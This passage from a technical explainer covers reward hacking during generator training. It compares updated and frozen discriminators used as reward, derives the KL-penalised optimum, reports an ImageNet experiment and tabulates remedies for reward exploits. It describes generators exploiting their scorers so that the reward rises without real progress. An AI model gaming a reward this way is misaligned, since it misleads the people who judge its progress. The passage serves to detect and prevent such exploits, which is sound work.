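When the scorer is a discriminator updated during training, the average reward may rise because the generator has improved or because the discriminator has fallen behind. If the discriminator keeps up perfectly and the generator comes to match the references, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two and gives every output the same score. The reward curve is then a poor measure of progress. Li and colleagues also found that, when labelled data were plentiful, updating the matching model during paraphrase training worked less well than keeping it frozen.

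Updating can also be unstable. A discriminator trained only on the latest outputs may stop penalizing an old exploit, and the generator can return to it. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot controllers to imitate a teacher, trains its discriminator on the learner's four most recent batches of outputs to reduce overfitting to one batch. It also uses training targets of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. The ideal discriminator then keeps its probabilities within that range, so its logit, which serves as the reward, stays between about −2.2 and +2.2.

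A run that updates its scorer also needs a fixed measure, such as the original scorer or a set of held-out scorers. Saving a copy of the discriminator after each update also helps, because outputs that fool an old copy but not the current one show that an earlier exploit has come back.

### A discriminator trained once and then frozen

In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) train a discriminator on real data and the base model's samples, then freeze it and use its logit as the reward. The base model is also the reference for the KL penalty.

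Let $q(y)$ be the probability of an output in the data and $p(y)$ its probability under the base model. If the discriminator sees equal numbers from both, its loss for an output to which it gives probability $D$ of being real is proportional to

$$-q\log D-p\log(1-D)$$

Setting the derivative $-q/D+p/(1-D)$ to zero gives $D=q/(q+p)$. The logit is therefore

$$\log\frac{D}{1-D}=\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

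*Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the same proof for noisy data, where the added noise ensures that neither probability is zero. Putting this reward into the formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta=1$, $p$ cancels and the optimum is the data distribution. Suppose people would write the vague frisbee caption 30% of the time, the precise one 69.99%, and the garbled one 0.01%. The generator's starting probabilities are 60%, 39% and 1%, so the rewards are −0.69, +0.58 and −4.6. The garbled caption now has the lowest reward, because the generator produces it 100 times as often as people do. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal generator overshoots the data distribution and produces the precise caption almost every time.

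Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested this on four image generators trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The discriminator was a linear layer on features from a frozen DINOv2 encoder. On one generator, SiT, FID improved from 9.38 to 2.62 when sampling without guidance. The gains were smaller with guidance, which strengthens the label's influence. Four preference scorers that had no role in training also gave all four generators higher scores.

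In a test of several values of the penalty $\beta$, the generated images matched real ones best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.2. The match got worse at 0.05 as some kinds of image disappeared, and at 0.025 the model collapsed. A frozen discriminator can therefore still be over-optimised. Training at $\beta=0.1$ was stable only with a second penalty on how sharply the discriminator's output changes around real images.

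The discriminator's features mattered more than its accuracy. A discriminator trained from scratch on the images identified 95% of them correctly but led to the worst generator. It may have relied on traces unrelated to visible quality. Restricting the discriminator to DINOv2 features avoids this, but the reward can then correct only what those features capture. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes the same limit for a simple discriminator that uses eight properties of a response, such as its length and topic. With so few inputs, people can at least tell what it rewards by reading its coefficients.

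This method suits a generator that has drifted from good data in ways that are hard to name. It can also be used before training on another reward. Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained models on ImageReward with and without the discriminator stage first, and the models that had it got higher HPSv2 scores for the same change in brightness and saturation. For captions, the discriminator would need to see the photograph as well as the caption, or it would learn only how people write.

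### Which remedy suits which symptom

| Symptom | Remedy to try first | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same visible defect appears across many prompts | A scorer for that defect | The generator finds another defect |
| Some scorers rate the exploited outputs highly and others do not | The minimum of the scores, or dropping the fooled scorer | One scorer blocks good outputs |
| Every available scorer rates the exploited outputs highly | A new scorer or discriminator trained on those outputs | It misses whatever its features do not record |
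| Scores within a group differ by less than the scorer's noise | A limit on the divisor, then pairwise comparison | The judge has a consistent bias |
| A new exploit follows each repair | An updated scorer, with old samples kept in its training | Training becomes unstable and the reward curve loses its meaning |
| Outputs drift from good examples in many small ways | A discriminator trained once, with $\beta$ near 1 | The generator copies faults in the examples |

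If none of these patterns is clear, a stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop takes less work than switching to a new scorer. Before any long run with a repaired reward, the reward should be tested on the outputs from the failed run that exploited the old one. It should now score them below ordinary good outputs for the same inputs. These outputs are better probes than hand-written ones because this generator is known to produce them.
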